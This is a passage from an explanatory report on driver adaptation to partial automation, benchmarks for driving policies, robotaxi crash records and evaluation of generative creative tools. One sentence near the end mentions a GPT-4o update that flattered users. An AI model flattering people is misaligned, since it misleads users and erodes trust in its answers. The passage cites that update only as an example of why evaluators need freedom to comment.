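Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B, but the increase in group A was not statistically significant, and group B's final figure comes from about nine minutes of distraction in only 36 minutes of driving. Group C, which provided far more data, was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning and hardly changed.

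The groups are also hard to compare. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software between groups, and group C's training emphasized the system's benefits more. Drivers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and may have done so when the road was easy. The study gives reasonable evidence that people do other things more often while using partial automation, but weaker evidence that this habit grows over a month.

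*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study of Tesla's Autopilot, shows more clearly that drivers learn from the system. Each of 14 people who had never used partial automation was given a Model 3. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention by sensing whether the driver turned the wheel slightly. If it sensed nothing, it displayed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

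The estimated rate of silent reminders rose from 262 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while the rate of escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had apparently learned how long they could ignore the silent reminders before the warnings escalated. The share of time they had both hands off the wheel around the silent reminders was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first.

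The reminders are an imperfect measure of attention. In about half the cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the silent reminder appeared, but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. One driver also accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Drivers stopped about two thirds of all alerts by nudging the wheel, which proves very little about whether they were watching the road. IIHS president David Harkey similarly said in Shift into Safe News' *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will nudge it.

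### Whether failures keep people alert

Newer cars can monitor drivers with eye tracking, which is harder to fool than a steering sensor. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a hands-free system with eye tracking in a driving simulator in Munich. It warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute. In two studies, 45 people each made five 25-minute city drives, one or two days apart.

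In the first study, the system handled everything until it failed. In the second, it sometimes reached a limit, gave four seconds' warning and switched off. Nkusi and colleagues concluded that these limits helped drivers judge how far to trust the system, kept them watching and improved how they intervened. But even with eye tracking, they found an alarming number of critical responses when the system failed without warning.

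This suggests a problem for developers, because improving a system removes some of the experiences that remind people to watch it. The two Munich studies used different participants, so the comparison between them is not conclusive. *Mind the road* (2025), a simulator study that also recorded brain activity, found no overall effect of automation or time on how quickly drivers reacted to hazards. Reactions slowed slightly over time with automation and stayed about the same in manual driving.

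The design of the controls may help too. Some systems stop steering when the driver turns the wheel, while others stay on and let the driver make small adjustments. In an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, drivers with the second kind were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. The owners reported their own behavior, and they had chosen different brands of car. If the effect is real, systems that stay on would also keep drivers in some practice and give developers small corrections without a full takeover.

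### The first seconds after a takeover

Drivers need time to regain steady control after taking over. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had 15 people take over on a test rig and steer around an obstacle while sensors recorded their eye movements and arm muscles. For the first second, they hardly steered. From about two to six seconds they tended to oversteer, and after about six seconds their steering settled. A car at 80 km/h covers about 133 metres in six seconds.

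Experienced drivers took less time than novices to understand the situation. The study measured change within a single takeover, so it does not show that years of automation make people worse at driving. It suggests that developers should be careful about copying the first few seconds of an emergency correction, which may include the driver's overshoot as well as the right response.

Real takeovers show a similar period of danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers and studied 6,206 in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those 2,031 cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off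 than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

Some of this is unavoidable, because the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have slowed the car enough. Without data on comparable emergencies in manual driving, we can't tell from these figures how much the automation delayed drivers' responses. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before the system switched off.

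Wang and Zhou also used the drivers' braking to model how people follow other cars, then applied the model to the period before takeovers, when the automation was driving. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car ahead loomed larger than it would have if their car had driven like the model. A developer could use this comparison to identify takeovers that the car's driving probably prompted. This becomes more useful as such takeovers get rarer.

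### Explanations that help people predict the car

If a car rarely fails, its supervisor has few chances to learn its weaknesses. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations can help supervisors learn them. They used a planner from the driverless-car company Motional. The planner had learned from 80 hours of expert driving to score 146 candidate paths by how human-like they were.

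The researchers replaced the planner's final scoring step with two steps. The first estimates how well a path and its surroundings match labels such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The second scores the path using only those estimates, so the car bases its decision on the same labels the driver sees on the screen. In simulation, the modified planner drove about as well as the original.

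On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The screen showed a high probability of a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the "close to cyclist" label stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began engaging the system at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner had not been set up to receive information about cyclists. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked. The driver had therefore learned about a serious weakness from runs that appeared to go well.

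In a third case, the car stopped near parked vehicles, and the driver thought it had stopped because of a passenger pick-up zone. The label gave the vehicles as the reason, and the car moved off when the driver repositioned it further away from them. For this test, the team used a simpler version that produced labels alongside its decisions rather than basing the decisions on them, so the labels were less certain to reflect the real cause.

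The researchers then showed recordings of these events to people online. The explanations improved the understanding of 8 out of 9 Motional staff and 27 out of 30 members of the public. Another 100 people watched scenes from public roads in Las Vegas. One group saw the labels, and a control group saw basic information about the car's motion.

The labels improved people's answers about what the planner had detected, why it acted as it did and what it would do in a different situation, but only for surprising events. The effect on prediction was 0.61 standard deviations, so a typical person with the labels would predict better than about 73% of people without them. The labels had no significant effect for unsurprising events.

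On average, only 23% of the labels the classifier assigned were correct, although it found 77% of the cases where a label applied. Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors can be useful because they show what the planner has failed to learn. But the people in the Las Vegas test were watching short recordings, and a driver who sees wrong labels every day might stop reading them. The study also didn't test whether better predictions lead to better takeovers.

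### Writers who work with AI

In creative work, the main concern is that people's own ideas become more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing whether AI had helped.

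Access to five AI ideas raised the stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included whether the story seemed publishable. The writers who had scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained most, and their stories were rated up to 26.6% better written. The most creative writers gained little. But stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more, so each writer had reason to use a tool that made the collection as a whole less varied.

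Later work mostly supports this pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People working with AI did slightly better on creative tasks than people working alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were less varied, by 0.86 standard deviations.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found a different result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 people suggested unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier participants' ideas, some of which had been replaced with AI ideas. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's suggestions more varied but did not make individual suggestions more creative. In this study the AI ideas were added to a shared pool, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers could use one as the starting point for a whole story. The way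 people receive AI ideas may therefore matter as much as whether they receive them.

Taking the tool away does not always undo its effects. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users lost their advantage when they worked without it, but their ideas were still more alike 30 days later. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,100 people, in which help could improve performance while people had it but hinder their later unassisted work. These were brief exercises, so they provide little evidence about professional writers who use AI for years.

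This sameness could weaken one of the main protections against narrowing in models, which is to keep adding human-made originals to the training data. In the earlier lighthouse example, adding 10% originals, split evenly between the two styles, held the photographic share at 79%. If 70% of the originals were photographic because AI tools had already influenced the people making them, the share would settle at 88%.

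### Paid raters

Raters' working conditions also affect what a system learns. In 2023 *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Researchers who want careful answers often pay more. Kenny and colleagues, for instance, paid their online participants $15 an hour to encourage good written responses.

Workers paid by the task have a reason to finish quickly, and AI makes that easier. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that the workers used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The proportion may be lower for preference comparisons, because clicking on the better of two pictures takes less effort than writing a summary.

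Raters' hidden use of AI is worse for a developer than an openly automated rater, because nobody knows which judgements to check. Suppose people had no preference between photographs and the alternative, but 40% of the paid raters secretly passed on the choices of the AI rater in the earlier example, which favoured photographs. The measured human preference for photographs would then be 54%.

Rating jobs can also be insecure. *Wired* reported in 2025 that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products had lost their jobs, and that some feared they had been training an automated replacement. When experienced raters leave, the developer loses people who know how to apply the instructions to difficult cases. New raters may apply the instructions differently, which can look like a change in public taste. Giving new and experienced raters some of the same comparisons would help the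 developer distinguish a change in raters from a change in taste.

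## Judging whether the teaching worked

Tests of a driving policy that take less effort generally provide weaker evidence. Computing the error on recorded driving takes little time, while collecting a meaningful record of deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Simulators, human ratings and counts of takeovers fall in between. Creative tools have no crash record, so their most convincing tests depend on who judges the work and what question the judges answer.

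### Distance from the human's path

The easiest driving test to run is open-loop and measures the average distance between the planned path and the human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this error with published closed-loop scores from Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

| System | Open-loop error, metres | Closed-loop driving score |
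|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 |

The scores don't fall steadily down the table, as they would if the error predicted driving well. UniAD has the smallest error but the second-worst score. Wang and colleagues give a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction, but the correlation calculated from the table's seven rows is −0.14. With so few systems, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

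The error can still identify a very bad system. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models in simulated scenes rebuilt from real traffic, and the model with the largest error also drove worst. Among the better models, VAD had the smallest error, but UniAD drove best. The error is more useful for comparing versions of one design. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, within a single family of Waymo models, lower error correlated with fewer failures in simulation.

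One reason for the mismatch is that distance is a poor measure of quality. If a driver passes a fallen branch 1.5 metres to the right, a plan to pass it 1.5 metres to the left is three metres from the driver's path at that point, though it may be just as safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that recordings may leave out how the car's controls would turn the plan into movement.

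### NAVSIM and nuPlan

NAVSIM also uses recordings, but it scores what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds while the other vehicles kept to their recorded movements:

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5P}{12}$$

$N$ drops to 0 if the car is at fault in a collision, and $D$ drops to 0 if it leaves the drivable area. $T$, $C$ and $P$ are scores from 0 to 1 for time to collision, comfort and progress. A plan that scores 0.85 for progress and 1 for everything else gets 0.94 overall, regardless of the path the human driver took. A later version also checks whether the car obeys traffic lights, but it ignores any violation that the human driver also committed.

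This score predicts closed-loop driving much better. Wang and colleagues found eight systems with results on both tests, and NAVSIM put 25 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order as Bench2Drive. The progress mark alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, compared with 0.45 for the collision mark. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so the collision mark did little to distinguish them.

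SafeDrive had the best collision score and came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. But they also say the version they used reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so this explanation is uncertain. Running the same system twice can also change its score by about five points.

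nuPlan, which contains 1,300 hours of real driving, can run the policy in closed loop. According to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), a rule-based planner more than 20 years old beat all the leading learned planners there. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found that learned planners did best in open-loop tests and a rule-based one did best in closed loop. But the simulated traffic followed much the same rule as the winner, which may have given it an unfair advantage. DriveZero's learned teacher has since outscored even a replay of the human driver, though it too drove among simplified cars.

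Tests in scenes rebuilt in 3D cover perception as well as planning, but the other traffic often replays its recorded movements. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test based on real recordings and one in which the traffic reacts. KE:SAI went further by running the same weights on all six of its benchmarks, which makes it harder to get a good result by tuning a model to one test.

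### Human ratings of planned paths

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) tests driving systems on 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. It compares a system's planned path with paths that people have rated, not only with the path the driver took. If raters approve of passing a fallen branch on either side, a plan that takes either side can score well.

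The test is still open-loop, so the raters judge a path before anyone knows what following it would lead to.

### Takeovers per mile

Counting takeovers on real roads avoids the flaws of simulators, and the result is easy to understand, but it can mislead because it depends on which roads people drive. A system might need a takeover every 10 miles in cities and every 100 miles on motorways. If owners do 90% of their driving on motorways, they take over 19 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 53 miles. If they later split their driving evenly between the two, they take over 55 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 18 miles. The takeover rate nearly triples even though the system has not changed.

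The takeover rate also depends on the drivers. A nervous driver takes over early and an inattentive one may not take over at all, so a falling rate can mean better software or worse supervision. A takeover that prevents a crash counts the same as one made to enter a car park.

A fairer test would run the old and new software on the same routes, with trained supervisors who don't know which version is driving. Developers could then replay each takeover in simulation to estimate whether the car would have hit anything. Driverless cars have no takeovers to count. Waymo's can request help from remote staff, but those requests are not takeovers.

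### How many miles a safety claim needs

Crash records measure harm directly, but the worst crashes are rare. If a fleet has a constant risk of $\lambda$ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

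A fleet needs to drive 250 million miles ($3/0.000000012$) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

The US rate is now lower. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. The 2025 figure raises the distance to about 273 million miles. FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise it to 294 million. But the rate was lower in the first half of 2025 than in the second, so the full-year figure is the safer comparison.

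These distances assume no deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 431 million miles to show that it matched the 2025 rate. To show that it was at least twice as safe, it would need about 545 million miles with no deaths. The calculation also assumes that the fleet's driving stays the same, although developers update the software during that time. And the national rate includes motorways and country roads, so a city taxi service needs to be compared with a local rate.

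Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so it takes fewer miles to show that a system has a lower rate of them. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and driving 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show a lower rate.

### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

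| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate. That difference is far too large to be chance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a separate conclusion about deaths.

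The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by area. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the adjustment accounts for only a small part of the reduction.

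Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but only those in which something touches its car. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count. The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the comparison shows that the cars are an improvement on present traffic, but not that they are safer than an alert, sober person.

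An outside study found broadly similar results. For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. *Rise of the machines*, the study's abstract, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

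IIHS also warns that researchers can't keep sorting reports by hand as fleets grow. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. The choice of roads is a more serious limitation. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. There were no driverless freeway trips during the IIHS study period, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's own analysis also excludes freeways.

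### The freeway problems of November 2026

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

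After similar incidents in the spring, Waymo had paused freeway rides, changed the software and recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company filed two recalls on 19 November. One was over closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other was over police officers directing traffic by hand, a problem it had already fixed.

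These failures don't contradict the crash figures. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 closed-lane incidents in the recall filing. None caused a collision or injury, so they wouldn't add to a crash count even if it included freeways. But a car that drives among road workers is dangerous even if it doesn't hit one, so regulators also need records of near misses and traffic violations. The problem also returned after a software fix, which shows why developers must retest many variations of the same kind of situation after an update.

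### The investigations of Tesla

A crash rate for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would measure the driver and the software together. NHTSA's investigations look at particular faults instead.

In October 2024, NHTSA began examining how Tesla's FSD system performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust after four crashes, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, it had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering more than 3.2 million vehicles. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the agency found evidence that the system could fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver in time, and that it sometimes lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

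NHTSA has looked at nine crashes. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about a third of them, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. An engineering analysis means NHTSA thinks the problem may be real and significant, but it is not a finding of a defect. It can end in a recall or no action.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving over reports that they ran red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using the system entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

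Neither investigation shows how often these faults occur, because a count of reports is not a rate and some incidents go unreported. Even a report that the system was on doesn't show what caused a crash. Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that federal investigators confirmed the driver had overridden the system in one fatal case. Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three other deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, but the federal records for these are redacted.

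The investigations also don't show whether imitation caused the behaviour. A car might run a red light because it copied drivers who did, because its cameras missed the light, or because later training rewarded progress too strongly. To separate imitation from the other causes, Tesla could train two versions that differ only in whether the examples include drivers running red lights, then test both at the same simulated junctions. Removing bad driving from the examples probably won't help if the cameras never detect the vehicle ahead in fog.

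### Blind comparisons of creative work

An image or text generator's score can also rise without its output getting better, so the basic test is a blind comparison. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt, in random order, and don't know which generator made which. The developer should choose the prompts in advance and use the first output from each generator, because picking the best of ten would partly test the judgment of the person picking.

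More comparisons give a more precise result. If raters choose the new version in 58 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 48% to 68%, so the two versions may be equally good. With 580 wins in 1,000, the interval narrows to about 55% to 61%. These intervals assume independent comparisons, and repeated judgements of the same prompt are not independent. A thousand judgements of ten prompts mostly show how the generators handle those ten, so it is better to use many prompts with a few judgements of each. For portraits, the two sets of faces should also be about equally attractive, since raters tend to favour pictures of attractive people.

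The raters should be people whose choices did not train the reward model. If the original raters like glossy pictures, training will produce glossy pictures, and the same people will approve of them. Recruiting new raters through a different company or in a different country may reveal this bias. A second reward model is a weaker check because it may share the first one's bias.

Expert panels can notice faults that ordinary users miss or don't mind, so developers should decide in advance whose opinion matters for the product. A tool for novelists has to satisfy different people than a tool that writes birthday cards. Experts should also be able to comment freely, as some of OpenAI's testers did on the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

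### Variety and unusual requests

A comparison of single outputs can't detect a loss of variety, because each picture may look good on its own. The developer has to generate many outputs for each of many open prompts and sort them into kinds. If $p_k$ is the share of kind $k$, one useful summary is the effective number of kinds:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

An even split between photographic and charcoal lighthouses gives 2. A split of 73% to 27% gives 1.65, and one of 98% to 2% gives 1.04, which is almost the same as having a single style.

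Checking for rare styles takes a large sample. The rule for deaths per mile applies here too: if a style is missing from $n$ pictures, its true share could still be as high as about $3/n$. If there are no charcoal drawings among 50 pictures, their true share could still be about 6%, and it takes 300 pictures without one to lower that limit to 1%. The developer should compare the results with the reference model and, where possible, with people's answers to the same prompts. The developer should also check quality, because even random noise would count as extremely varied.

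The last test is whether the generator still follows unusual requests. A developer can compare an open prompt, such as a lighthouse at dawn, with one that specifies a charcoal drawing. If 2% of the pictures from the open prompt are charcoal and 97% from the specific one are, users can easily override the default. If only 40% from the specific prompt are charcoal, they often can't.

The requests should go against the generator's usual style, such as flat lighting, a plain face, a child's clumsy drawing or a poem without rhymes. A rater then checks each requested detail separately and doesn't judge whether the output is attractive. The developer should keep these prompts out of training and also run them on the reference model. If the reference model already failed to follow a request, preference training didn't cause the failure.
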